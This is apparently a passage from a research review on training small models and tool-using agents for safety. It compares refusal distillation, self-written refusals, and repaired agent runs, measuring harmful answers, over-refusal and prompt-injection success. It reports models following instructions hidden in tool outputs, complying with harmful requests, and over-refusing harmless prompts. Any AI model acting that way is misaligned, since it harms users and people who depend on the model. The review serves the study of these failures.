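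Training an agent on completed tasks may not teach it to stop when a task is impossible. One of Lù and Reddy's benchmarks includes 26 infeasible tasks, for which the agent should report that the task can't be done. The teacher got 13 of them right. The 9B student got one right before training and none afterwards, although its overall score on that benchmark rose from 2.2% to 9.7%. The numbers are small, and the student could barely recognize impossible tasks to begin with, but it did not pick up this skill from the teacher even as it got better at completing possible tasks.

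Developers can also alter the trajectories so that a safe habit has to depend on relevant information. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) does this for asking for confirmation. Its training data describe each tool's effects, and the tools are renamed in a third of the simulated runs. This prevents a student from learning to ask whenever it sees a particular name and encourages it to use the description instead.

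## Experiments with refusals and safety reasoning written by stronger models

Research on chat models addresses safety more directly than the agent experiments did, because several groups have trained small student models on refusals and counted harmful answers before and after training. Some also counted how often the student refused harmless requests. Most of the tests use single requests without tools.

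### Three students trained on o1-mini's responses

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, had OpenAI's o1-mini respond to 28,190 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They trained three student models on the responses, then tested them on 3,150 prompts from a different collection. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (garbled or irrelevant). On the same test, 3.1% of o1-mini's answers were unsafe. The table gives the percentage of the students' answers that were unsafe.

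| Student | Untrained | All o1-mini responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |

After training on a safer model's responses, the Gemma student gave unsafe answers four times as often as before. Its unsafe answer rate was between 18.8% and 21.6% in all five repeat runs, so chance doesn't explain the increase. The Qwen student's smaller increase also appeared in repeat runs. The Llama student's rate did not reliably change, ranging from 11.7% to 13.9% across four runs, with runs both above and below its starting rate. In three of those runs, however, its share of safe answers fell from 77% to about 71% because more answers were invalid.

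The results for larger students suggest that size alone does not explain the loss of safety. The share of unsafe answers rose from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B, from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B, and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B. The increase was smaller for the larger student in the Gemma and Qwen families, but far greater for the 13B Llama than for the 8B one. These comparisons also mix model generations, so the model family and the original safety training may matter as much as the number of parameters.

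An anonymous study from the same period, *To Distill or Not to Distill: Knowledge Transfer Undermines Safety of LLMs*, has similar findings. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that student models can become less safe when trained on either a teacher's text or its token probabilities, and that training on the probabilities does more damage.

### Careful answers and plain refusals

Zhang and colleagues partly blame "boundary" responses, which are technically safe but discuss a sensitive topic at some length. Another model classed 33% of o1-mini's responses as boundary cases, 57% as simple refusals and 10% as neither. Training only on the simple refusals made the Qwen and Llama students safer than they had been before training, and reduced Gemma's loss of safety by more than half.

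The averaging argument is one possible explanation. o1-mini reasons before it answers, but the students trained only on its final answers. A student that can't tell from the prompt alone which requests to refuse will sometimes respond to a harmful one with a careful discussion. In one example, a prompt asked in Korean how to prepare an anthrax letter. o1-mini refused in a few sentences, while the trained Llama student gave safety precautions for the sender, followed by a reminder that the law forbids such acts. The student's answer reads like a responsible one but still helps the attacker. The paper doesn't show how the untrained Llama answered, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that training caused it.

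Training on simple refusals may also have succeeded only by making the students more likely to refuse. Both training sets lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 4 to 9 points, so the students evidently did not refuse everything. But Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, so their results can't rule this explanation out.

### Refusals that the student writes itself

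Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, have the student write its own safety data. They start from the prompts of SafeChain, an earlier dataset that labels each prompt as harmful or benign, and proceed as follows:

1. Before each harmful prompt, they insert an instruction: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
2. The student writes its reasoning and its refusal.
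3. The student answers the benign prompts without any added instruction.
4. A separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, discards unsafe answers.
5. They delete the instruction and fine-tune the student on what remains.

Even the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, could write acceptable refusals when instructed to refuse. The classifier rejected fewer than 5% of its answers to harmful prompts. But the student supplied only the wording and the reasoning, since the dataset's labels determined which prompts came with that instruction. To know when to refuse without it, the student still has to find a difference between harmful and benign prompts that it can detect by itself.

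### Why a student's own answers change it least

The theory in *THINKSAFE* concerns how much the student must change to fit the training data. For a given prompt, let p be the untrained student's probabilities over all possible answers, and let α be the probability that the filter accepts one of its answers. If we drop the rejected answers and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, each accepted answer gets probability p⁺ = p/α.

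Now let r be the distribution of answers in some training set, all of which pass the filter. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(r‖p) is the average of log(r/p) over answers drawn from r, and it measures how far the training answers are from the student's own. Since p = α · p⁺ for every accepted answer, log(r/p) equals −log α plus log(r/p⁺). Averaging gives the lemma:

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺)

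The first term does not depend on who writes the answers. The second term is zero only when r = p⁺, so the student's own accepted answers require the smallest possible change.

Suppose a student complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, refuses curtly 15% of the time and refuses with an explanation 5% of the time. Then α is 0.2, and 75% of its refusals are curt and 25% are explained. Training on refusals in that proportion gives a divergence of −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats. Using a teacher that explains 90% of its refusals adds 0.95 nats, even though its refusals are no safer.

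A student that complies 80% of the time yields few refusals to train on, which is why ThinkSafe adds the instruction. The instruction may also change which kind of refusal the student writes, and the theorem accounts for this. Let λ be the share of harmful prompts, and let G_b and G_h be the teacher's average extra divergence, KL(r‖p⁺), on benign and harmful prompts. Let H be the extra divergence that the instruction causes on harmful prompts. Then

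teacher's divergence − ThinkSafe's divergence = (1 − λ)G_b + λG_h − λH

Self-written data are closer to the student whenever the right-hand side is positive. H is zero if the instruction multiplies the probability of every acceptable refusal by the same factor, for example if it raises curt refusals from 15% to 60% and explained ones from 5% to 20%. Lee and colleagues also derive an upper bound on H, and this bound grows as the instruction favors some refusals over others. H is not guaranteed to be small, but the student did predict the training data well. Under the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for data from a larger teacher.

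The formula has no term for model size, so a teacher as small as the student can still be a poor match if it writes differently. The theorem covers how much of the student's existing behavior the training data preserve, not safety. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that divergence alone does not determine how the trained student performs.

### Harmful answers and over-refusal in Qwen3 students

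Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with several other kinds of training data. Three of them matter most here:

- Fixed refusals: 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts, each preceded by the same short line of thinking.
- SafeChain: 40,000 reasoning traces and answers from a much larger DeepSeek model.
- STAR-1: 1,000 traces in which a larger teacher reasons about a safety policy, selected by another model for quality.

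They measured harmful answers on three collections of harmful prompts (HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak), and over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest containing words or topics that people associate with harm. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the three collections, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

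| Training data | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 / 5.2 | 46.6 / 1.2 | 29.8 / 0.8 | 26.0 / 0.4 |
| Fixed refusals | 30.7 / 83.6 | 26.7 / 61.6 | 24.2 / 32.0 | 18.1 / 37.6 |
| SafeChain | 60.4 / 0.0 | 49.6 / 1.6 | 41.5 / 2.0 | 38.9 / 1.2 |
| STAR-1 | 48.4 / 22.4 | 30.6 / 10.8 | 24.9 / 6.8 | 18.3 / 6.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 37.4 / 6.4 | 22.5 / 2.0 | 5.8 / 2.8 | 5.6 / 1.2 |

Of the 0.6B students, the one trained on fixed refusals gave the fewest harmful answers, but it also refused more than four in five harmless prompts. It gave harmful answers to 36% of the WildJailbreak prompts, many of which disguise what they ask for, but to only 12% of the StrongReject prompts. The student would produce this pattern if it were reacting to alarming words.

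The next table converts these results into d′. It counts every harmless answer to a harmful prompt as a refusal, which is only roughly right.

| Training data | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Fixed refusals | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SafeChain | – | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| STAR-1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| ThinkSafe | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

(The 0.6B student trained on SafeChain refused no harmless prompts, so its d′ has no finite value.)

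Fixed refusals and STAR-1 reduced harmful answers at every size but made the students worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. ThinkSafe improved this ability, measured by d′, at every size. Small differences in the table are unreliable because the lowest refusal rates come from only one to four refused prompts. The gap between STAR-1 and the untrained 8B student is more reliable, at 17 refusals versus one.

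Lee and colleagues' results suggest that training increases over-refusal more in smaller students, although they draw no conclusion about size themselves. Compared with the untrained student, training on fixed refusals raised over-refusal by 78 percentage points at 0.6B, 60 at 1.7B and 31 at 4B. Training on STAR-1 raised it by 17, 10 and 6. Smaller students thus seem to learn to refuse more readily than they learn when to refuse. The trend stops at about 4B, however. The 14B and 32B students trained on fixed refusals still refused 35% and 39% of the harmless prompts.

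The trend also reverses in the other family that Lee and colleagues tested, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Training on fixed refusals produced an over-refusal rate of 8% at 1.5B, 44% at 7B and 50% at 8B. The 1.5B student's rate of harmful answers only fell from 67.0% to 66.4%, so its low over-refusal rate reflects that it had hardly learned to refuse at all, rather than better judgment. A small student can therefore refuse too much or too little, and its size alone doesn't predict which.

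### What differed besides the author of the refusals

SafeChain increased harmful answers most on StrongReject, from 66.45% to 72.84% at 0.6B, from 36.10% to 57.51% at 1.7B, from 8.31% to 41.21% at 4B and from 4.47% to 38.95% at 8B. On WildJailbreak, the source of SafeChain's prompts, harmful answers fell slightly at every size. ThinkSafe used the same prompts and reduced harmful answers on all three tests, so the prompts can't explain the difference between the two methods.

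ThinkSafe's student was instructed to refuse, so the two datasets differ in more than which model wrote them, and comparing them doesn't show that a student should never train on another model's answers. Lee and colleagues tested what happens without the instruction. They sampled five ordinary answers per prompt from the student and kept a prompt only if all five were safe, which is SafeChain's filtering rule. On Qwen3-8B, training on these answers raised the average of the four safety scores (three for harmful answers and one for over-refusal; lower is better) from 19.6% to 21.3%, while ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5%.

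Without the instruction, the student's own answers did not help with safety. Part of the reason is the filter, which requires five safe answers in a row. A prompt that the student answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of passing, so the dataset mostly contains prompts the student already handles. SafeChain may have the same weakness, in which case the missing refusals could explain much of its poor results.

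A fairer way to test whether it matters which model writes the data is to give another model the same instruction. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5B DeepSeek-R1 student each write refusals and benign answers, then trained each on the other's data. Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 22.6 points, to about 42%. This was lower than either model's accuracy before training, since the DeepSeek-R1 student had scored about 54%. The two models are nearly the same size, so this is good evidence that a mismatch in how models write can do harm even without a large gap in capacity. A 7B and an 8B model also lost reasoning ability when they exchanged data.

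The evidence that self-written refusals are safer does not hold for students that were unsafe to begin with. The 1.5B DeepSeek-R1 student's safety average rose by 14.3 points with Qwen's refusals but only by 8.0 with its own. The 7B DeepSeek-R1 student's average rose by 25.3 points with another model's refusals and by 14.3 with its own. Both students lost some reasoning ability when trained on other models' refusals.

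Among Qwen models up to 8B, smaller models do seem to lose more reasoning accuracy. SafeChain lowered average reasoning accuracy by 5.1 points at 0.6B, 3.9 at 1.7B and 0.5 at 4B, and raised it by 2.6 at 8B. This resembles the learnability gap. But accuracy fell by about 3 points at 14B and 32B, which a lack of capacity doesn't explain.

Including reasoning in the refusals helped most students, but not the smallest Qwen model. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the self-written refusals, the safety average of the 8B DeepSeek-R1 student worsened from 19.1% to 33.7%. The safety average of Qwen3-0.6B improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, although its accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 2 points. Asking the 0.6B student to analyze the risk or intent of the request while writing its refusals also gave worse results than simply telling it to refuse.

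### Harmless requests beside harmful ones

The training data for fixed refusals and STAR-1 came from harmful prompts, whereas ThinkSafe's also included ordinary answers to harmless ones. That difference may matter more than who wrote the refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) used a version of ThinkSafe's method to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics.

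Training on only the student's own refusals cut harmful answers on the three general collections from 26.26% to 0.14%, but it raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%. Self-written data therefore did not protect against over-refusal, because every training example was a refusal.

Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers fixed most of the over-refusal. In two matched runs, over-refusal was 15.2% when the helpful answers came from SafeChain and 5.2% when the student wrote them and a classifier confirmed they weren't refusals, but the run with the student's answers had a modestly higher rate of harmful answers. The source of the answers and the checking both differed between the runs, so López-Ávila and colleagues don't attribute the drop in over-refusal to either one.

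The researchers then tried to teach judgment more directly. For each harmful prompt, a generator wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic but with a different purpose. A request for propaganda about a ballot measure might become a request to explain the arguments on both sides. The researchers added about 5,000 of these counterparts to the training data and tested the student on 1,539 separate pairs.

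| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without harmless neighbors | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.8 |
| With harmless neighbors | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.9 |

This is the best evidence among these studies that training can improve judgment itself, because a student that had merely become less ready to refuse would have stopped refusing far more harmful prompts. The main weakness is that one generator produced both the training and the test pairs, so the student may have learned to recognize harmless requests by some quirk of that generator. The researchers had not finished checking for near-duplicates between the two sets, and the result covers only one topic and one main student.

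### Teacher-written safety reasoning that worked

Small student models can benefit from training on a stronger model's safety reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six students with 0.5B to 14B parameters on traces from seven reasoning models. Each teacher received the relevant safety policy and wrote reasoning that cited it before answering. They then filtered the traces and removed the policy from the prompts, so the students had to learn it from the teacher's reasoning.

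They then attacked two of the students with another language model that kept rewriting its request when refused. Training lowered the attack's success rate from 88% to 68% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5-7B. A student that recognized only a few phrasings would be unlikely to make these gains against an attacker that adapts. The smaller student gained much less, though it also had a smaller teacher. The evaluation covered attacks, mathematics and general knowledge but no harmless requests that look dangerous, so some of the improvement may be over-refusal.

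Larger teachers produced safer answers themselves, but Pathmanathan and Huang found that neither a teacher's size nor its own safety reliably predicted how safe its students became. Small teachers clearly weakened their students' other abilities. For example, a 14B student lost about half its score on mathematics and general knowledge after training on traces from a 1.5B teacher. The evidence doesn't support choosing a weak teacher because its traces are simpler.

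The trained students were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had first produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers usually contained safety reasoning too, so students could produce this reasoning without reaching the right decision. This fits the earlier finding that the opening sentence of a distilled model's trace can determine whether the model refuses.

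Pathmanathan and Huang trace the failures to habits the student apparently kept from before training. The trained student's internal processing resembled the untrained student's more when it gave unsafe answers than when it gave safe ones. Choosing whichever of eight answers was least like the untrained student cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, but lowered performance in mathematics and general knowledge by 8% to 11%.

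*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) found that a small student can learn safe behavior from a teacher's outputs but lose it after further fine-tuning. Attacks on a 1.7B student trained on outputs from a safer teacher of the same size succeeded only 0.31% of the time before the further fine-tuning and 15.47% of the time after it. The paper concludes that lasting transfer needs both a teacher that learned safety during pretraining and feedback on answers the student writes itself.

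### Bringing out what the student knows, or teaching something new

Many of these results make sense if the student could already recognize most harmful requests and training only made it act on that knowledge. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a copy of the student as the teacher, with a constant vector added to the copy's internal activations so that it refuses every request, even harmless ones. The student writes answers to only 100 harmful prompts, and training moves its probabilities for 50 refusal-related tokens toward the teacher's.

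For Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, with no loss in average general ability. The rate fell only slightly for the two Llama students, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%. A teacher that refuses everything can't show a student when to refuse, so the student must have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones on its own. The change may simply have been too small to disturb other behavior, and these students already refused most harmful requests.

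Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, reach a similar view by a related method. Their teacher is a copy of the student with a hidden instruction to refuse harmful prompts or to help with benign ones, and it corrects the student's answers token by token. They found that the two copies differ mostly within the first ten tokens of an answer and on words such as "Sure" and "Here". In their measurements, ordinary fine-tuning removes only part of this difference, even when the student wrote the training data. Their method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was largest for the smallest students.

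A student needs some knowledge of safe behavior before it can learn from its own refusals. Lee and colleagues warn that their method assumes earlier safety training, which a base model may lack. The 1.5B DeepSeek-R1 student, which had little such knowledge, still gave harmful answers to 74% of the StrongReject prompts after training on its own refusals, down from 82%. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B went from 66% to 34% with the same method. The DeepSeek-R1 student improved more with Qwen's refusals than with its own, so a teacher seems most useful when the student has little safe behavior to draw on.

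Fu and colleagues propose a check that developers can run before training. They add an instruction to the untrained student's prompt and count how many of its unsafe answers to harmful prompts become safe. In three models, instructions that changed more answers also produced safer students, without more over-refusal, although the researchers tried only three instructions per model. Because the check uses only harmful prompts, a student that can refuse when told to could pass it without being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Developers could instead tell the student to refuse only harmful requests, give it a mix of harmful requests and similar harmless ones, and count both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. A student that does well can already tell the two apart and mainly needs practice doing so. One that refuses at random, or refuses everything, needs examples that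 show it the difference.

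## Experiments with repaired trajectories

A chat model that refuses a harmful request has finished its task, but an agent often has to refuse one instruction and still carry out another. In FATE, Yin and colleagues train tool-using agents to do this with repairs of the agents' own failed runs. Their comparison of these repairs with a stronger model's is the closest direct test of what a weak agent learns from corrected trajectories.

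### How FATE repairs a failed run

One round of FATE works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a set of development tasks. A checker scores each run from 0 to 1 on security, usefulness, avoidance of over-refusal, and validity of the tool calls.
2. For each run that falls short on any score, the agent receives the task, the failed run and the checker's feedback, and writes eight repaired runs.
3. If the task is executable, software resets the environment, carries out each repair and scores it again.
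4. A filter selects the best-balanced repairs, 2,048 per round.
5. The agent trains on them with supervised fine-tuning. It then writes eight new repairs per failure, and reinforcement learning favors those that score above the group's average.

The main experiments use two rounds. The filter is necessary because many of the agent's raw repairs are unsafe, incomplete or mere refusals. For a legitimate task under attack, a repair needs at least 0.6 for usefulness and 0.7 each for avoiding over-refusal and for validity. The filter then drops any repair if another one is at least as good on all four scores and better on one. This is how it would treat four repairs of the failed email run, with made-up scores:

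| Repair | Security | Usefulness | Avoids over-refusal | Validity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the date, forwards the price list | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Fails on validity |
| Refuses the whole task | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Fails on usefulness and over-refusal |
| Tells the user the date, leaves the calendar alone | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | Passes, but the next repair beats it |
| Enters the date, sends nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Kept |

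If several repairs survive, FATE favors those with a high value of

r = Σ wₘzₘ − λ · max wₘ(1 − zₘ)

where the z are the four scores and the w are their weights. The second term penalizes the worst weighted shortfall, so a repair can't win by excelling on one score and failing on another. Security has the largest weight for attacked tasks, but the filter sets no minimum for it. An insecure repair could therefore enter the training data if the agent wrote nothing better and its tool calls looked valid.

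### Results from 0.6B to 32B

Yin and colleagues test the trained agents on held-out tasks from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, the user's task is legitimate but an attacker has hidden instructions in the tool outputs. In AgentHarm, the user's own request is harmful. The agents choose their own actions in both benchmarks, so the tests cover the states those actions lead to. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training.

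| Qwen3 agent | Attacks that succeed | Attacked tasks completed | Harmful requests carried out | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 88.4 → 71.8 | 7.1 → 20.3 | 84.4 → 46.9 | 6.3 → 50.0 |
| 1.7B | 86.2 → 65.3 | 8.6 → 27.1 | 81.2 → 34.4 | 9.4 → 62.5 |
| 4B | 83.8 → 59.8 | 10.8 → 33.4 | 78.1 → 25.0 | 12.5 → 71.9 |
| 8B | 81.2 → 54.0 | 13.2 → 39.2 | 71.9 → 12.5 | 15.6 → 81.2 |
| 14B | 91.6 → 44.5 | 5.8 → 50.4 | 75.0 → 18.8 | 12.5 → 81.2 |
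| 32B | 68.4 → 38.4 | 22.6 → 56.6 | 62.5 → 9.4 | 25.0 → 87.5 |

Every agent became safer and completed more of the attacked tasks, so none got safer just by giving up. But hidden instructions still succeeded 72% of the time against the smallest agent and 38% against the largest. Refusing a user's harmful request seems much easier to learn than ignoring a hidden instruction while finishing the task.

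Smaller agents gained less from training, which removed about a fifth of the successful attacks at 0.6B, a third at 8B and almost half at 32B. Each agent trained on its own repairs, so the smaller ones may have gained less because they wrote worse repairs or because they learned less from good ones. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that weak agents may not write good repairs for complex failures. A stronger model's repairs might therefore help most at 0.6B or 1.7B, but the comparison with a stronger model covers only the 8B agent.

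There is some evidence that the 8B agent became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its refusals of harmful requests rose from 15.6% to 81.2%, while its unnecessary refusals on AgentDojo fell from 10.4% to 8.2%. With these as the hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 2.3. These values are rough because the harmful and harmless tasks come from different benchmarks and may differ in other ways besides harmfulness.

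The trained 8B agent also judged other agents' trajectories well, correctly classifying 77.8% of those in ATBench, a separate collection, as safe or unsafe. Yin and colleagues give no score for the untrained 8B agent, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy came from training on the repaired trajectories.

### Repairs by the agent and by a stronger model

These are the results for the 8B agent with different training data, in percent:

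| Training data | Attacks that succeed | Attacked tasks completed | Harmful requests carried out | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 13.2 | 71.9 | 15.6 |
| Its own failed runs, unrepaired | 83.4 | 10.8 | 75.0 | 12.5 |
| Its own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| Its own repairs, chosen for security alone | 55.2 | 28.6 | 14.1 | 70.3 |
| Repairs by a stronger model | 56.8 | 34.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |
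| FATE without reinforcement learning | 57.2 | 36.1 | 17.2 | 75.0 |
| Full FATE | 54.0 | 39.2 | 12.5 | 81.2 |

The stronger model's repairs produced 82% to 92% of FATE's improvement, depending on the measure, compared with 57% to 74% for unfiltered self-repairs. An 8B agent can therefore learn a good deal of safe behavior from another model's corrections. These results show no sign of the harm that strong teachers sometimes did to small students in mathematics.

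The quality of the repairs mattered more than whether they came from the agent itself. Without the filter, the agent carried out 28.1% of harmful requests instead of 12.5%, a much larger difference than the one between the stronger model's repairs and FATE. It is unclear whether filtering mattered more than who wrote the repairs, because Yin and colleagues do not state whether they filtered the stronger model's. If they did, the two sources of repairs were about equally good. If they did not, the stronger model's unfiltered repairs were clearly better than the agent's unfiltered ones and partly made up for the missing filter.

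FATE's small lead over training on the stronger model's repairs may also come from reinforcement learning. Without that stage, FATE matches the stronger model almost exactly, and Yin and colleagues do not say whether the agent trained on the stronger model's repairs also had one. FATE did worse with fewer self-repairs per failure. With four instead of eight, its rates were 56.8% for attacks and 17.2% for harmful requests, the same as with the stronger model. With one, they were 63.8% and 34.4%. At least at 8B, an agent that writes several repairs and has a reliable checker apparently does not need a stronger model to write them.

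An agent trained on repairs chosen for security alone resisted attacks almost as well as one trained with FATE, but it completed only 28.6% of the attacked tasks, compared with 39.2% for FATE. This is consistent with the agent having learned to stop too readily, although Yin and colleagues do not report how often it refused unnecessarily. Training on unrepaired failures, which demonstrate the unsafe act, made the agent slightly worse on every measure.

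### Doubts about the numbers

The paper does not give the size of its AgentHarm test set, but nearly all the results are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 tasks. If so, the agent carried out 11 harmful requests after training on the stronger model's repairs and 8 after FATE, a difference that chance could easily explain. With unfiltered repairs it carried out 18, and the difference between this and the 8 with FATE is more convincing, at about twice its standard error.

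Yin and colleagues report averages over three training runs, which would normally include many values that are not multiples of 1/64. They also report the same four results for unfiltered self-repair and for a version of FATE with a quarter of the usual checking, although these should be different experiments. They repeat the unfiltered figures on their project page.

The results for other model families are surprisingly uniform too. Across five models from five developers, with roughly 8 to 14 billion parameters each, the share of attacked tasks completed rose by 25.8 to 26.2 percentage points. Separate training runs on different models rarely agree so closely. An independent replication would be more useful than further analysis of small differences in these tables, though none of this shows that the main finding is wrong.

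### Feedback that the agent lacks in use

FATE trains the agent on prompts that differ from those it receives in use. During training, each repair follows a prompt that contains the failed run and feedback such as "followed the injected instruction". When the agent later works as an email assistant, it receives only the user's request and the tool outputs.

The agent can therefore reduce its training loss by reading the feedback instead of learning to recognize danger. In the repaired trajectories, the agent ignores an injection if the feedback reports one, and goes ahead with the task if the feedback reports over-refusal. The test results suggest that the trained agent keeps some of this behavior without the feedback. A simple check would be to train a second agent on the same repairs with only the original task in the prompt, then compare the two agents' d′.

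The mismatch also weakens the claim that the agent's own repairs stay close to its normal behavior. Yin and colleagues prove that their selection rule maximizes the repairs' expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the repairs the agent writes after reading the feedback. But those repairs may be far from anything the agent would do without the feedback.

A FATE repair usually restarts the task. In the paper's email example, the agent reopens the message, extracts the flight arrival time and updates the travel note, instead of starting with the dangerous message already drafted and having to delete it. FATE therefore trains the agent on repairs of its own failures, but does not necessarily train it to recover partway through one, whereas an expert takeover would.

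### Other tests in states the agent reaches itself

Few studies compare who writes the safety corrections for agents, but several others train or test agents on what happens in their own runs. *Beyond Task Completion* trained a 9B agent that operates a computer from screenshots. The training data combined ordinary tasks, tasks in which the agent avoids a planted hazard and then finishes, and refusals of harmful requests.

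After supervised fine-tuning, the agent completed 49.7% of the ordinary tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. It also avoided 66.3% of the attacks in OS-BLIND, where harmless instructions lead into risky situations. Further reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised task completion to 54.2% and lowered attack avoidance to 64.3%, so the agent kept most of its safe behavior.

*Beyond Task Completion* found that the refusals accounted for most of the improvement in attack avoidance. The trajectories that avoided hazards preserved more of the agent's ability at a similar level of attack avoidance. These results call for caution because OS-BLIND's instructions are harmless and its main score also rewards an agent that stops.

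In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) train agents with reinforcement learning, without written corrections. Another model compares pairs of an agent's own runs and picks the safer and more appropriate one, and training favors the runs that win. Agents may insert an explicit safety check before an action. The tests include AgentHarm's harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts, which differ only in intent. The last column is calculated from the two refusal rates.

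| Agent | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 1.8 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 2.2 → 2.0 |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 1.7 → 2.1 |

The method increased refusals in an agent that refused too little and reduced them in one that refused too much. Both got better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones, while the 4B agent mostly became more likely to refuse. These results don't show that preferences work better than corrections, because Agarwal and colleagues used different agents and training tasks from Yin and colleagues. But they do show that matched harmless tasks are useful, since Phi-4 would appear to have become less safe without them.

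*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) addresses harmful requests spread over several turns. The researchers show the untrained agent a collapsed view of each task and have it write eight responses. They attach selected safe responses to states recorded in real runs just after the user's final request. They discard two of the 78 recorded states, in which the agent has already done the harm.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) trains reasoning models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 became safer with much less data than under ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to training on the model's own failures, which expose its weaknesses. The comparison did not include recovery trajectories from another model, so it can't show whether the model had to generate the failures itself.

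### The cost of knowing the answer in advance

Anyone who repairs a failed run knows something the agent did not know at the time. A corrector who knows the outcome can write steps that nothing the agent had seen would justify, and the repaired run still passes a check of its outcome. The cleanest measurement of this harm comes from a mathematics experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*.

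Lee, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 problems twice, once with only the problem and once with a hint, which gave the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only solutions with correct answers, removed the hint, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each set.

The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as the untrained model's 95.2%, while the copy trained on solutions written toward a known answer scored 78.9%. On 60 harder competition problems, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. Shortening the first copy's training solutions to match the length of the second's hardly changed its result, so length does not explain the second copy's lower scores.

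The instruction caused most of the drop in score. When the model saw the answer but was told to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the trained copy scored 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, and the answer still visible, the trained copies scored 93.7% and 94.3%.

Solutions that stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning were the most harmful to train on. A model trained only on these scored 64.2%, compared with 86.2% for one trained on the rest. Deleting the line that first stated the answer from these solutions raised the score to 88.8%. The student trained on answer-guided solutions also learned to state its final answer early. It did so on 48.7% of new problems with no answer in the prompt, compared with 36.5% for the other student, and it failed to reach any answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%.

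This is strong evidence that a correct outcome does not make a trace good training data, but it is less clear how much it applies to a weak safety agent. When a 1.7B student trained on the 8B model's solutions, it scored 6.9 points lower on average if the 8B model had known the answer in advance, but the drops in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points. Training on either kind of solution left the student below its untrained score of 92.6%. Lee and colleagues also found no reliable drop on multiple-choice tests, where the student picks an answer with little derivation. A decision to send or withhold a file may be closer to multiple choice, unless the agent first has to gather evidence over several steps.

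Reading a trace may not reveal that it was written backward from a known answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization* (2026) notes that such reasoning can keep its surface quality and accuracy. Kim, Luo and colleagues found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that a teacher with rich extra information also expresses less uncertainty. They attribute losses in its students' mathematical reasoning to this missing doubt.

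### Repairing the student's own draft

A corrector can know the answer and still write useful repairs if it has to work from the evidence. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) test this in *Beyond the Answer* with a method called ReDiST, using questions that require connecting facts from several supplied documents.

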